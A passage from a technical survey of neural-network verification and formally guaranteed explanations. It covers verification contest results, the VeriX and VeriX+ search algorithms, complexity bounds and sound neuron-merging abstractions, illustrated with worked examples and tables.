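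These results are about the worst case. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification contest included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, using a construction much like the one above. Four verifiers solved all 100.

### What current verifiers can handle

The contest runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants in the previous edition had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one, which discourages guessing.

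In 2026, α,β-CROWN won, using a combination of the linear bounds and branch and bound described above. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came a close second, and PyRAT came third. Ladner and colleagues observe that, as in the year before, the best tools compute linear bounds on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound loop.

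SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, indicates roughly how much the branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if they fail. It settled 46% of the main-track queries. On a set of malware classifiers it proved 120 claims, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. But on ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it proved 54, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN.

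ACAS Xu also shows how much verifiers have improved. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of about two minutes per query.

Results for α,β-CROWN on other kinds of network are more mixed:

| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
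|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ImageNet photographs | Convolutional (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | Residual | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
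| Traffic signs | Binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has no undecided queries, while the vision transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller, have the most. The size of the box and the number of unstable neurons both matter a great deal. Box sizes in the ImageNet queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. Another set of contest queries uses networks rewritten by Relusplitter, a tool that increases the number of unstable neurons without changing the function the network computes. The rewritten networks are harder to verify than the originals.

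The percentages also depend on how each set's proposers picked its queries. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets after removing the cases that basic linear bounds could prove, so verifiers would do better on a random sample of images. Another set, chosen partly for difficulty, uses image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness. α,β-CROWN left 22 of the set's 60 queries undecided, but it had timed out on only 5% of queries on the full test sets for those classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

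Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are still hard to verify. Their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and both operations are difficult to bound tightly with linear functions. The contest's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification feasible. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That result calls for caution because the α,β-CROWN team had already removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, which leaves little chance of catching a verifier that wrongly reports a proof. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other sets.

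Binarised networks restrict weights or activations to −1 and 1, which saves memory and energy. Their activation function jumps from one value to the other at zero, so linear bounds on it are loose near the jump. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign queries, but α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them, so there may have been few true claims to prove.

The exact methods described above do not work for smooth activation functions such as sigmoid, which have no finite set of linear pieces. Branch and bound still works if the verifier splits the range of a neuron's input into smaller intervals and bounds the curve on each. On power-grid models containing sigmoids, sines and cosines, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 queries and PyRAT settled 40, so success on such networks depends heavily on the tool.

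Computing an explanation takes many checks, so the time per check has to be multiplied by the number of checks. The contest allowed an average of 20 minutes for each of the 18 ImageNet queries. Even at one minute per check, freeing the 50,176 pixels of an image one at a time would take about five weeks for a single explanation.

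## Shrinking the set until no feature can be dropped

The usual way to compute a minimal explanation is to start with the whole input and remove features until nothing more can go. Chinneck and Dravnieks introduced this deletion method in 1991 for a different problem, finding a small set of contradictory constraints in a linear program. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, built a system around it for neural networks that classify images. The algorithm is short:

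1. Let S contain every feature.
2. Take the next feature i in some chosen order.
3. Use the verifier to check whether S without i is sufficient.
4. If it is, remove i from S. Otherwise, keep i in S for good.
5. After the last feature, return S.

For the small network at (1,1,1), we let each free input range from 0 to 1 and consider the features in the order x3, x1, x2. The margin is 2x2 − 0.5.

- With x3 free, the margin is 1.5 throughout, so x3 goes.
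- With x1 free as well, the margin is still 1.5, so x1 goes too.
- With x2 free as well, the verifier finds the counterexample (1,0,1), which gives A = 3 and B = 3.5. x2 stays.

The algorithm returns {x2} after three checks.

### Why one pass is enough

The algorithm never has to recheck a feature it kept, even though it frees others later. Suppose it kept feature i when the free features were F. The verifier must then have found an input z that changes the class and differs from the original only in i and in features from F. After that, the algorithm only adds to the free features, so if we drop i from the final set, z is still a permitted input and still changes the class. This holds for every feature in the final set, so the set is minimal. It is also sufficient, because the verifier certified each removal.

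The counterexample z must change feature i, since otherwise it would refute a set that the verifier had already certified, but it keeps every other feature of the final explanation fixed. An explanation with k features therefore comes with k different counterexamples, each changing exactly one of those features along with some of the free ones. Wu, Wu and Barrett point out that these counterexamples take no extra computation. For an image of a handwritten 1, they use the counterexamples to show which pixels in the explanation rule out an 8, which rule out a 5 and which rule out a 2.

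With an incomplete verifier this argument fails, because the algorithm may keep a feature without having a counterexample. To measure the effect, Wu, Wu and Barrett replaced their exact solver with DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds without splitting into cases. On MNIST, with a radius of 5% of the brightness range, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs, with a radius of only 0.5%, it grew from 357 to 385 pixels and the time hardly changed. Linear bounds are tighter on small boxes, so an exact solver had less to improve.

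### Different orders give different explanations

The small network has only one minimal explanation, so every order leads to {x2}. Most classifiers aren't like that. Take three yes/no features and a classifier that outputs "yes" when

x1 or (x2 and x3)

is true, and suppose that all three features are 1. If we free x1 first, the output can't change, because x2 and x3 are still 1. After that, neither x2 nor x3 can go, and the algorithm returns {x2, x3}. If we free x2 and x3 first, x1 alone guarantees the output, and the algorithm returns {x1}. Both sets are minimal, but only {x1} is minimum.

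Every minimal explanation M results from some order, such as one that puts all the features outside M first. The algorithm will free all of those features, because M is sufficient and stays sufficient when other features are added, and it will then keep all of M. So some order always leads to a minimum explanation, but n features have n! orders and nobody knows in advance which ones do.

The earlier example of a 784-pixel image shows how many minimal explanations there can be. With a radius of 0.02, any 499 pixels could be free at once, but no more, so every set of 285 pixels is a minimal explanation. There are more than 10^200 such sets. They are all the same size, so preferring small explanations doesn't help to choose between them, and the one a user sees depends entirely on the order in which the pixels are tested.

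A feature that the algorithm frees may still matter a great deal to the decision, even though Wu, Wu and Barrett call such features "irrelevant". Once the kept features are fixed, the guarantee holds without fixing the freed one. In the yes/no example, an order that starts with x1 makes x1 "irrelevant", although fixing x1 alone would have guaranteed the output.

### What the smallest explanation costs

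Suppose that the deletion algorithm returns a five-pixel explanation for an MNIST image, and we want to know whether it is the smallest. By brute force, we would have to show that no set of four pixels is sufficient, and there are about 15.6 billion of those. (Smaller sets need no separate check, since a sufficient set stays sufficient when it grows.)

This kind of difficulty is probably unavoidable in general. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved that for neural networks with yes/no inputs, deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, some easily checked condition holds?" Here X is the set of features to fix and Y is the values that the free features take. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder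 than any in NP or coNP. Even a verifier that answered every check instantly would not make minimum explanations easy to find, because no known method always finds one with a number of checks polynomial in the number of features. A minimal explanation takes only one check per feature.

Methods based on the hitting sets described earlier at least avoid trying every set. They build up the list of sets to hit from counterexamples:

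1. Start with an empty list of feature sets.
2. Compute a smallest set H that contains at least one feature from every set on the list.
3. Check whether H is sufficient. If it is, return H.
4. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample that changes only features outside H. Add the set of features it changes to the list, and go back to step 2.

For "x1 or (x2 and x3)", the first H is the empty set. The verifier might return the counterexample (0,0,1), which changes x1 and x2. The next H could be {x2}, and the counterexample (0,1,0) refutes it by changing x1 and x3. The smallest H is now {x1}, which is sufficient, so the search ends.

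The answer is a minimum explanation because every sufficient set must hit everything on the list, and no set smaller than H does. For the same reason, if we stop early, the size of H is still a lower bound on the size of any sufficient set. But step 2 is NP-hard, and the list can become exponentially long. Wu, Wu and Barrett note that such methods often need too much computation to converge for large models and high-dimensional inputs.

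A compromise is to compute a minimal explanation and bound how much larger it is than the minimum one. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, use a verifier to find lower and upper bounds on the size of the minimum explanation. Any minimal explanation gives an upper bound. Counterexamples that change non-overlapping groups of features give a simple lower bound. If there are 40 such counterexamples, every sufficient set needs at least one feature from each group, so it has at least 40 features. If the deletion algorithm returns 50 features, its explanation is at most 25% larger than necessary. Bassan and Katz also group features into "bundles", which makes explanations shorter and easier to read. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, Bassan and Katz's method is much slower than VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, and has no public code.

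### Fewer checks

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, which uses one check to test whether many features can be freed together.

One of its two search methods resembles binary search. It splits the ordered list of features into two halves and checks whether it can free the whole first half. If so, it frees those features and tries the second half. Whenever a half fails, the algorithm splits it again, until it reaches single features. Suppose there are eight features and only the sixth has to stay. The check succeeds for features 1–4 together, fails for 5–8, fails for 5–6, succeeds for 5, fails for 6, and succeeds for 7 and then for 8. That makes seven checks instead of eight, but if only one of 784 pixels has to stay, about 30 checks are enough.

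The explanation is the same as the one-at-a-time algorithm would return for that order. If a batch passes, each of its features would also have passed in turn, because each of those checks covers a smaller box.

The other method adapts QuickXplain, an algorithm that Junker published in 2004 for over-constrained problems. It also checks the first half of the list, but if that fails, it checks the second half before splitting either one. If the second half passes, the method frees it before returning to the first. This can change the order in which it frees features, and therefore which explanation it finds.

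On the yes/no classifier, with the order x1, x2, x3, the one-at-a-time algorithm and the binary search both return {x2, x3}, while QuickXplain returns {x1}, the minimum explanation, after five checks. QuickXplain first tries to free x1 and x2 together, which fails, and then x3 alone, which passes. Next it tries x1, which fails now that x3 is free, and then x2, which passes. The fifth check confirms that x1 has to stay.

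Both methods can also increase the number of checks, because a failed check on a batch doesn't settle any single feature. Wu and colleagues derive the best and worst cases. For 784 pixels, they work out as follows:

| Method | Checks if every pixel can go | Checks if every pixel has to stay |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 784 | 784 |
| Binary search | 2 | 1,295 |
| QuickXplain | 10 | 1,566 |

Testing features in batches helps when the order contains long runs of features that can be dropped together. When most of the remaining features have to stay, testing them one at a time is better, and the algorithm by De Palma and colleagues switches between the two methods.

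An earlier use of binary search, in *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), needed more checks. It frees features in order and searches for the first one that breaks the guarantee when added to those already freed. That feature has to stay, and the search starts again from the beginning. Each search takes about log₂(784), or roughly 10, checks on an MNIST image, so an explanation of 180 pixels would need about 1,800. Wu and colleagues report that in the experiments by Izza and colleagues, the number of checks always exceeded the number of features.

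### Cheaper checks and parallel ones

VeriX+ also saves time on checks that fail. Its solver tries to rule out the nine rival classes one query at a time, and the class it can't rule out is usually one that already had a high score. VeriX+ therefore tests the rivals from highest score to lowest and stops at the first one it can't rule out. This order saves no time on a successful check, which has to rule out all nine.

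Counterexamples can replace some checks. Suppose a batch fails, and the counterexample changes two undecided features, i and j, along with some free ones. We can set i back to its original value and run the network again, which takes almost no time. If the class is still wrong, j has to stay. We can then restore j instead, to test i. If both runs give the wrong class, both features have to stay, and we know this without another call to the verifier.

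The search is hard to run in parallel because, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, features that can each be freed alone can't always be freed together. Suppose several processors each test a different feature against the same free set. Any feature for which a processor finds a counterexample has to stay, because the counterexample remains valid however many features the algorithm frees later. But if the processors find that each of their features can be freed, the algorithm can't safely free them all. In "x1 or (x2 and x3)" with everything fixed at 1, either x1 or x2 can be freed, but freeing both can change the output. Izza and colleagues search in parallel for several counterexamples at once, which suits large explanations, in which many features have to stay, better than small ones.

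### VeriX and VeriX+ in practice

Wu, Wu and Barrett tested VeriX with the exact solver Marabou and a limit of 300 seconds per check. Their main MNIST network had two hidden layers of 10 neurons each and 92% accuracy. Their traffic-sign network was a small convolutional network that classified the ten most common types of sign. On average, an explanation contained 181 of 784 pixels for digits and took 175 seconds to compute. For signs, it contained 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 854 seconds. Anchors took 13 seconds for digits and 26 for signs, but its explanations were larger (495 and 558 pixels) and had no guarantee.

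These networks are tiny, and the time needed rises quickly with network size. In a separate test at a radius of 3%, explaining an MNIST image took 161 seconds for a network with two layers of 10 neurons, 616 seconds for one with two layers of 30, and 83 minutes for a small convolutional network. Explaining a traffic sign took 3.6 hours with the same convolutional design. With DeepPoly in place of the exact solver, VeriX took half an hour per image on an MNIST network with about 51,000 ReLU neurons, but the explanations were larger than necessary.

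Wu and colleagues then compared VeriX+ with VeriX on six networks similar in size to the small ones above. Each fully connected network has two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and each convolutional network has two convolutional layers with four channels each and a layer of 20 neurons. The radius was 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets. They used the first 100 test images in each case and left out those with empty explanations.

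| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ with binary search | VeriX+ with QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 pixels, 92 s | 180 pixels, 28 s | 179 pixels, 32 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s | 101 pixels, 47 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529 pixels, 615 s | 334 pixels, 150 s | 333 pixels, 196 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s | 355 pixels, 330 s |
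| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 pixels, 438 s | 466 pixels, 239 s | 466 pixels, 317 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s | 553 pixels, 482 s |

The VeriX+ columns combine several changes, which Wu and colleagues also tested separately. On the convolutional GTSRB network, starting with the most likely rival class cut the time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds. Adding binary search cut it to 394 seconds, and a better order of features cut it to 251. Binary search saved 88% of the time on the convolutional MNIST network, where 13% of the pixels had to stay, but only 18% on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, where 58% had to stay.

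The smaller explanations come almost entirely from the better order. With the old order, QuickXplain reduced the average explanation on the fully connected GTSRB network from 529 to 485 pixels. With the new one, it changed the average by only 0.2 pixels and took about 30% longer. QuickXplain seems mostly to compensate for a bad order, so it is probably not worth the extra time once the order is good. On MNIST, neither change affected explanation size much, and Wu and colleagues speculate that the original explanations were already close to the minimum.

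Later papers use different versions of these baselines. Boumazouza and colleagues compare their method with VeriX+, which they consider the best available compromise between size and time. Bassan and colleagues compare theirs with the one-at-a-time algorithm, as in VeriX. Cutting that algorithm's time by, say, 40% is a smaller gain than binary search alone achieved on most of the networks above, so speed-ups from the two lines of work aren't comparable. The two approaches could still be combined, by using a faster check in a search that needs fewer checks.

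### Choosing the order

A good order starts with the features that are easiest to free. VeriX estimates which these are by changing one pixel at a time, either setting it to zero or inverting its brightness, and recording how much the score of the predicted class falls. It then goes through the pixels from least to most sensitive. Finding this order takes one run of the network per pixel, which is little computation compared with verification.

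Wu, Wu and Barrett compared the sensitivity order with 100 random orders for each of the first 10 MNIST test images. The sensitivity order almost always gave the smaller explanation. In their larger test, explanations on MNIST averaged 181 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294 with a random order. On traffic signs, the sensitivity order was only slightly better, averaging 357 pixels compared with 384.

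A likely reason is that the ranking measures the wrong change. Setting a bright pixel to zero is a large change, but the explanation only has to hold for changes of up to ε. VeriX+ instead lets one pixel at a time vary by up to ε, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score, and tries to drop the pixels with the highest bounds first. This is the order that made the GTSRB explanations 37% smaller.

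Both rankings look only at the score of the predicted class, which can mislead. In the small network at (1,1,1), letting x3 vary between 0 and 1 can lower A from 5 to 4, while x1 and x2 can each lower it to 3. This correctly puts x3 first but ties x1 with x2, even though x2 determines the decision and x1 has no effect on it, because x1 lowers B by as much as it lowers A. Ranking by the margin instead correctly puts x2 last, since varying x2 can reduce the margin to −0.5, while varying x1 or x3 leaves it at 1.5. De Palma and colleagues use a ranking of this kind, but Wu and colleagues found that the lower bound on the predicted class worked best in their tests, so this example may not be typical.

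Bassan and colleagues compared three orders on an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons:

| Order | Mean explanation size (pixels) | Standard deviation | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sensitivity | 153.2 | 135.7 | 90 |
| By Shapley value | 175.7 | 150.1 | 93 |
| Plain order of the pixels | 231.5 | 160.7 | 98 |

Ordering features by sensitivity made the average explanation a third smaller than the plain order did. The gap between sensitivity and Shapley values is only 22 pixels, which is small relative to the variation between images, and its reliability is hard to judge without the differences for each image. The appendix also describes the sensitivity order inconsistently, which could mislead anyone repeating the experiment. The least sensitive features come first in one passage, but the order is "descending" sensitivity in another. Only the first order makes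 sense for getting small explanations.

Boumazouza and colleagues object that the whole approach is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that. The guarantee still holds, since with a complete verifier even the worst order gives a set that is sufficient and minimal. But the order affects what a user can infer from the set. When a decision has many minimal explanations, the unproven heuristic ranking helps to choose among them, so a feature may be missing from the explanation only because it came early in the order. Boumazouza and colleagues propose a method that avoids this dependence by using linear bounds to free whole batches of features without a fixed order.

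## Merging neurons so that each check is cheaper

The searches in the previous section save time mainly by making fewer checks, but each check still runs on the full network. We can also run the check on a smaller network, as long as any proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. Researchers call the smaller network an abstraction of the original.

### Proving a property on a simpler system

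Abstraction is older than neural network verification. Suppose a program starts a counter at 0 and repeatedly adds 4, and we want to prove that the counter never reaches 7. We can record only whether the counter is even or odd, which replaces infinitely many states with two. The counter starts even, and adding 4 keeps it even, so it never reaches 7, which is odd. The proof is valid because the two-state system includes every behavior of the real one.

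The simple system also allows behavior that the real one doesn't. The counter never reaches 6 either, but we can't prove this from evenness alone, because 6 is even. So when a proof fails on the simple system, the property may still hold for the real one. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues described how to use failed proofs to decide which details to restore. Abstraction with refinement is now common in checking hardware and software.

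For a neural network and a box of permitted inputs, the requirement is that

no counterexample in the abstract network ⇒ no counterexample in the original network

The linear bounds and zonotopes from earlier are abstractions too. They simplify what the verifier records about each neuron but leave the number of neurons unchanged. The methods below reduce the number of neurons, and the verifier can then apply linear bounds or zonotopes to the smaller network.

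### Merging by the direction of a neuron's effect

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons that push the network's output in the same direction. (In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella had instead simplified the activation function, by enclosing the sigmoid curve in rectangles, but they could only handle a few dozen neurons.)

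Elboher and colleagues prove claims of the form "the output never exceeds c", so they need a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. They first replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies and divide its outgoing weights among them. Each copy then has outgoing weights of only one sign, and raising its value moves the output in only one direction. Within a layer, they merge copies of the same kind as follows:

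- Each outgoing weight of the merged neuron is the sum of the corresponding outgoing weights.
- Each incoming weight is the largest of the corresponding incoming weights if the neurons raise the output, and the smallest if they lower it.

Repeating this leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, however many there were at the start.

For sufficiency, we need a lower bound on the margin, so "largest" and "smallest" swap places. In the small network, the margin is h1 + h3 − h2 − 0.5. h1 and h3 both raise it, so we can merge them. The incoming weights from x1, x2 and x3 are 2, 1 and 0 for h1, and 0, 1 and 1 for h3. The smallest of each pair are 0, 1 and 0, so the merged neuron computes ReLU(x2), with an outgoing weight of 2. This gives

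merged margin = 2x2 − h2 − 0.5 = 2x2 − 2x1 − x3 − 0.5

The true margin is 2x2 − 0.5. The merged margin never exceeds it, since x1 and x3 are never negative, but it can be much lower. At (1,1,1) it is −1.5 instead of 1.5, so a check on the merged network can't confirm the prediction even when every feature is fixed. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the original network outputs −6 for one input and the merged network outputs 6.

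a worked example in which the original network outputs −6 for one input and the merged network outputs 6.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using Marabou as the solver and restoring neurons whenever the merged network was too crude. With a limit of 20 hours per query, Marabou solved 58 of 90 queries with merging and 35 without it. On the queries that both versions solved, the median time fell from nearly 18 hours to 17 minutes. On 900 robustness queries, merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, but Marabou solved 805 with merging and 893 without it. Current verifiers settle the contest's ACAS Xu queries within minutes, so merging may not help them as much as it helped the 2019 version of Marabou.

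*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds a second operation, Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron raises the output and its lower bound if the neuron lowers the output. A frozen neuron no longer depends on the input, so Freeze closely resembles the method that Bassan and colleagues use for explanations.

### Interval weights and representative neurons

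Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge neurons without sorting them by direction. They give the merged neuron a range for each weight instead of a single number, and the resulting network produces a range of outputs.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal take the range from the smallest to the largest original outgoing weight and multiply it by the number of merged neurons. They multiply because the merged neuron represents the average of the neurons it replaces, and the sum of n values is n times their average. Suppose two hidden neurons each have incoming and outgoing weights of 1. For the input 1, both neurons output 1 and the network outputs 2. If we merge them into one neuron with the same weights, the network outputs 1, so the abstraction misses the true output. In the paper's example, two neurons are merged in one layer and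 two in the next, with weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11 between them. The original weights span [7, 11], so the new weight can be anything in [14, 22].

Merging neurons widens the ranges quickly. If we merge all three hidden neurons of the small network, the incoming weights become [0, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 1], so at (1,1,1) the merged neuron can take any value from 0 to 4. Its outgoing weight to A becomes 3 × [0, 1] = [0, 3], so A can be anywhere in [0, 12], although its true value is 5. The ranges can become far wider on larger networks. Ladner and Althoff (2023) point out in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* that a later method with interval weights shrinks the ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons in total, but the radius of the output ranges reaches 10^17.

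*DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that have nearly the same output on every input in a dataset. For two such neurons, it keeps one as a representative and adds the other's outgoing weights to it. Neurons that behave alike on the dataset may still differ on other inputs. According to Ladner and Althoff, 80–90% of the neurons remain if the merged network must have formal error bounds.

### Merging neurons by their range on one query

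Ladner and Althoff build a new abstract network for each query and use the query's own box of inputs to decide what to merge. Many neurons hardly vary over a small box. A sigmoid neuron, for example, outputs a value between 0 and 1, and on a given image many such neurons stay close to one end or the other. Bassan and colleagues use this construction to compute explanations. For a hidden layer and a box X, it works as follows:

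1. For each neuron i in the layer, compute an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] that contains its output for every input in X.
2. Choose a set M of neurons to merge.
3. Delete the neurons in M, together with their incoming weights.
4. For each neuron j in the next layer, multiply the interval of each deleted neuron by its weight to j, and add the results to the bias of j (the constant in its sum).

If wⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and bⱼ is the old bias, the sum entering neuron j is now

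Σ wⱼᵢhᵢ (over the kept neurons) + bⱼ + Σ wⱼᵢ[lᵢ, uᵢ] (over the merged neurons)

As in interval propagation, multiplying an interval by a negative weight swaps its ends. Because the bias is now an interval, the abstract network produces a set of possible scores for each input rather than a single list. It keeps the same input features and classes.

The intervals in step 1 take little computation because Ladner and Althoff apply interval propagation for only one layer, starting from the ranges of the previous layer's neurons. They delete the chosen neurons before computing anything more precise, so the verifier never has to build a zonotope for the full layer.

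Ladner and Althoff treat the merged neurons as one neuron with a constant output, plus an error. The constant can move into the next layer's bias, so no combined neuron remains in the network. They also show that the total error is the same however the merged neurons are grouped, so neurons don't need to resemble each other for the merge to be precise. For example, merging a neuron that stays near 0.2 with another that stays near 0.9 adds little error if their intervals are narrow and their outgoing weights aren't large.

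Ladner and Althoff choose neurons to merge whose intervals fit within a tolerance δ of some value, which is 0 or 1 for sigmoid neurons and 0 for ReLU neurons. In convolutional networks, neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so groups of neurons cluster around other values, and the method uses the midpoints of the neurons' intervals instead. The method automatically sets the share of neurons to keep, starting very low and raising it if the proof fails. A binary search finds a tolerance that gives roughly that share.

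A ReLU neuron whose sum is never positive in the box always outputs zero. Its interval is [0, 0], so deleting it loses nothing.

Most other verifiers can also check the merged network, because they can treat an interval bias as an extra input feature that can take any value in the interval.

### Why a proof carries over to the original network

The soundness proof shows that, for any input z in the box X, the values of the original network's kept neurons at every layer belong to the set that the abstract network computes for z.

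At the input layer, both networks have exactly z. Now suppose that the claim holds at some layer, and consider a neuron j in the next one. In the original network, the sum entering j has three parts:

- The contribution of the kept neurons is among those that the abstract network allows, because the claim holds at this layer.
- The contribution of the merged neurons lies in the interval added to the bias, because z is in X and each merged neuron's output therefore lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ].
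- The old bias is the same in both networks.

The original sums are therefore among those that the abstract network allows. Both networks then apply the same activation function, so the claim holds at the next layer too. The same argument applies at each later layer, up to the last, so the original scores at z always belong to the abstract network's output for z.

A set S is sufficient for the abstract network if, for every z in the box, the lowest possible score of the predicted class t is above the highest possible score of every other class j. If so, then

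score of t at z ≥ lowest abstract score of t > highest abstract score of j ≥ score of j at z

and the original network predicts t throughout the box. So S is sufficient for the original network as well. (Bassan and colleagues allow equality in the middle step, but then two classes could tie. The strict version rules this out.)

S can be sufficient for the original network without being sufficient for the abstract one. The abstract output can include combinations of scores that no input produces, and one of those combinations may favour another class.

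### The small network with every hidden neuron merged

In the small network, suppose we want to free x3 while x1 and x2 stay fixed at 1. Over this box,

- h1 = ReLU(2 + 1) is 3, so its interval is [3, 3]
- h2 = ReLU(2 + x3) lies in [2, 3]
- h3 = ReLU(1 + x3) lies in [1, 2]

We merge all three neurons. The score of A was h1 + h3, so it now lies in [3, 3] + [1, 2] = [4, 5]. The score of B was h2 + 0.5, so it lies in [2.5, 3.5]. A's lowest score is above B's highest, which proves that x3 can be dropped from the explanation, even though the abstract network has no hidden neurons left. The bounds guarantee a margin of only 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, whereas the true margin is 1.5 throughout the box.

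Next, we try to free x1 as well. For this box, the merged network gives the same overlapping ranges for A and B as interval propagation did earlier, so the check is undecided even though {x2} is sufficient.

The results match because, once we merge every hidden neuron, the scores depend only on a sum of weighted intervals, which is how interval propagation computes them. Merging therefore discards the dependence between neurons, in this case that h1 and h2 both rise with x1.

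Neurons that stay in the network keep their dependence on the input and on one another. Keeping more of them therefore moves the check from the precision of interval propagation toward the verifier's usual precision. When the check on the merged network is inconclusive, one can restore some of the merged neurons and try again.

### Each newly freed feature needs new bounds

The proof requires z to be in the box for which we computed the intervals. Ladner and Althoff show that one can reuse a merged network on any subset of that box. But freeing another feature makes the box larger, and a merged neuron may then take values outside its old interval.

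Reusing intervals from an earlier check can produce false certificates. Suppose we keep the merged network from the first check, with A in [4, 5] and B in [2.5, 3.5], and use it to decide whether x1 and x2 can also be removed from the explanation. The merged network has no hidden neurons left, so its output doesn't depend on the input. It would certify both removals, leaving an empty explanation, which implies that every input is in class A. But the original network assigns (1,0,1) to class B.

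An explanation method therefore has to recompute the intervals each time it tries to free a feature, though this takes little computation compared with the check itself. Merging by direction doesn't require this, because its inequality holds for all non-negative inputs, so a single merged network could be used for every check. However, it can't use the limits of a small box to become more precise. In the small network, it failed even with every feature fixed, whereas intervals for the specific box were tight enough to free x3.

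Reusing a merged network on subsets of its input box does help within a single check, because a verifier that splits the box produces only subsets of it. On an ACAS Xu query, Ladner and Althoff merged neurons once for the whole box and then split the box repeatedly. The merged network kept 61% of the neurons, and the total time fell from 7.4 to 4.2 seconds.

### A shortcut that isn't sound

The running example in the main text of Bassan and colleagues' paper uses a simpler calculation that could mislead anyone who copies it. Three hidden neurons have the ranges [3, 5], [3, 5] and [6, 7], with outgoing weights of 2, 1 and 1. The example combines the ranges into [3, 7] and multiplies this by the sum of the weights, 4, to get [12, 28], which does contain the true range of [15, 22].

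Bassan and colleagues warn that this calculation isn't sound in general. It works in their example because all the weights are positive. Weights with different signs can cancel in the sum even though the neurons' values don't.

The small network is a counterexample if we treat the margin, h1 − h2 + h3 − 0.5, as the output. At the input (1,0,1), the hidden neurons take the values 2, 3 and 1, which lie in the combined range [1, 3]. The weights 1, −1 and 1 add up to 1, so the shortcut puts the margin in [0.5, 2.5], and we would wrongly conclude that the network predicts A. The true margin is 2 − 3 + 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the network predicts B. The full construction also gives this value because it weights each neuron separately. Bassan and colleagues use the full construction in their method and illustrate it in an appendix.

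Mistakes like this are also easy to make in code. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose that verifiers output a two-part proof that an independent program can check. One part shows that the property holds for the abstract network, and the other shows that the abstract network covers the original. They expect such proofs to be shorter than proofs for the full network, but they present the work as preliminary and haven't yet measured this.

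### How many neurons can go, and how much time it saves

Ladner and Althoff measured how many neurons they could merge before proofs started to fail. They used two MNIST networks, one sigmoid and one ReLU, each with six layers of 200 neurons, and let every pixel change by up to 0.005. In the table, "verified" is the share of images they could still verify after merging, out of those they could verify with the original network.

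| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

In the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance removes more neurons but eventually makes some proofs fail. In the ReLU network, the tolerance barely changes the number of neurons kept, because most of the merged neurons output zero for every input in the box and are removed at any tolerance. Results also vary considerably between networks. On another set of MNIST networks, Ladner and Althoff kept only 5–15% of the neurons at a radius of 0.01 and still verified every image.

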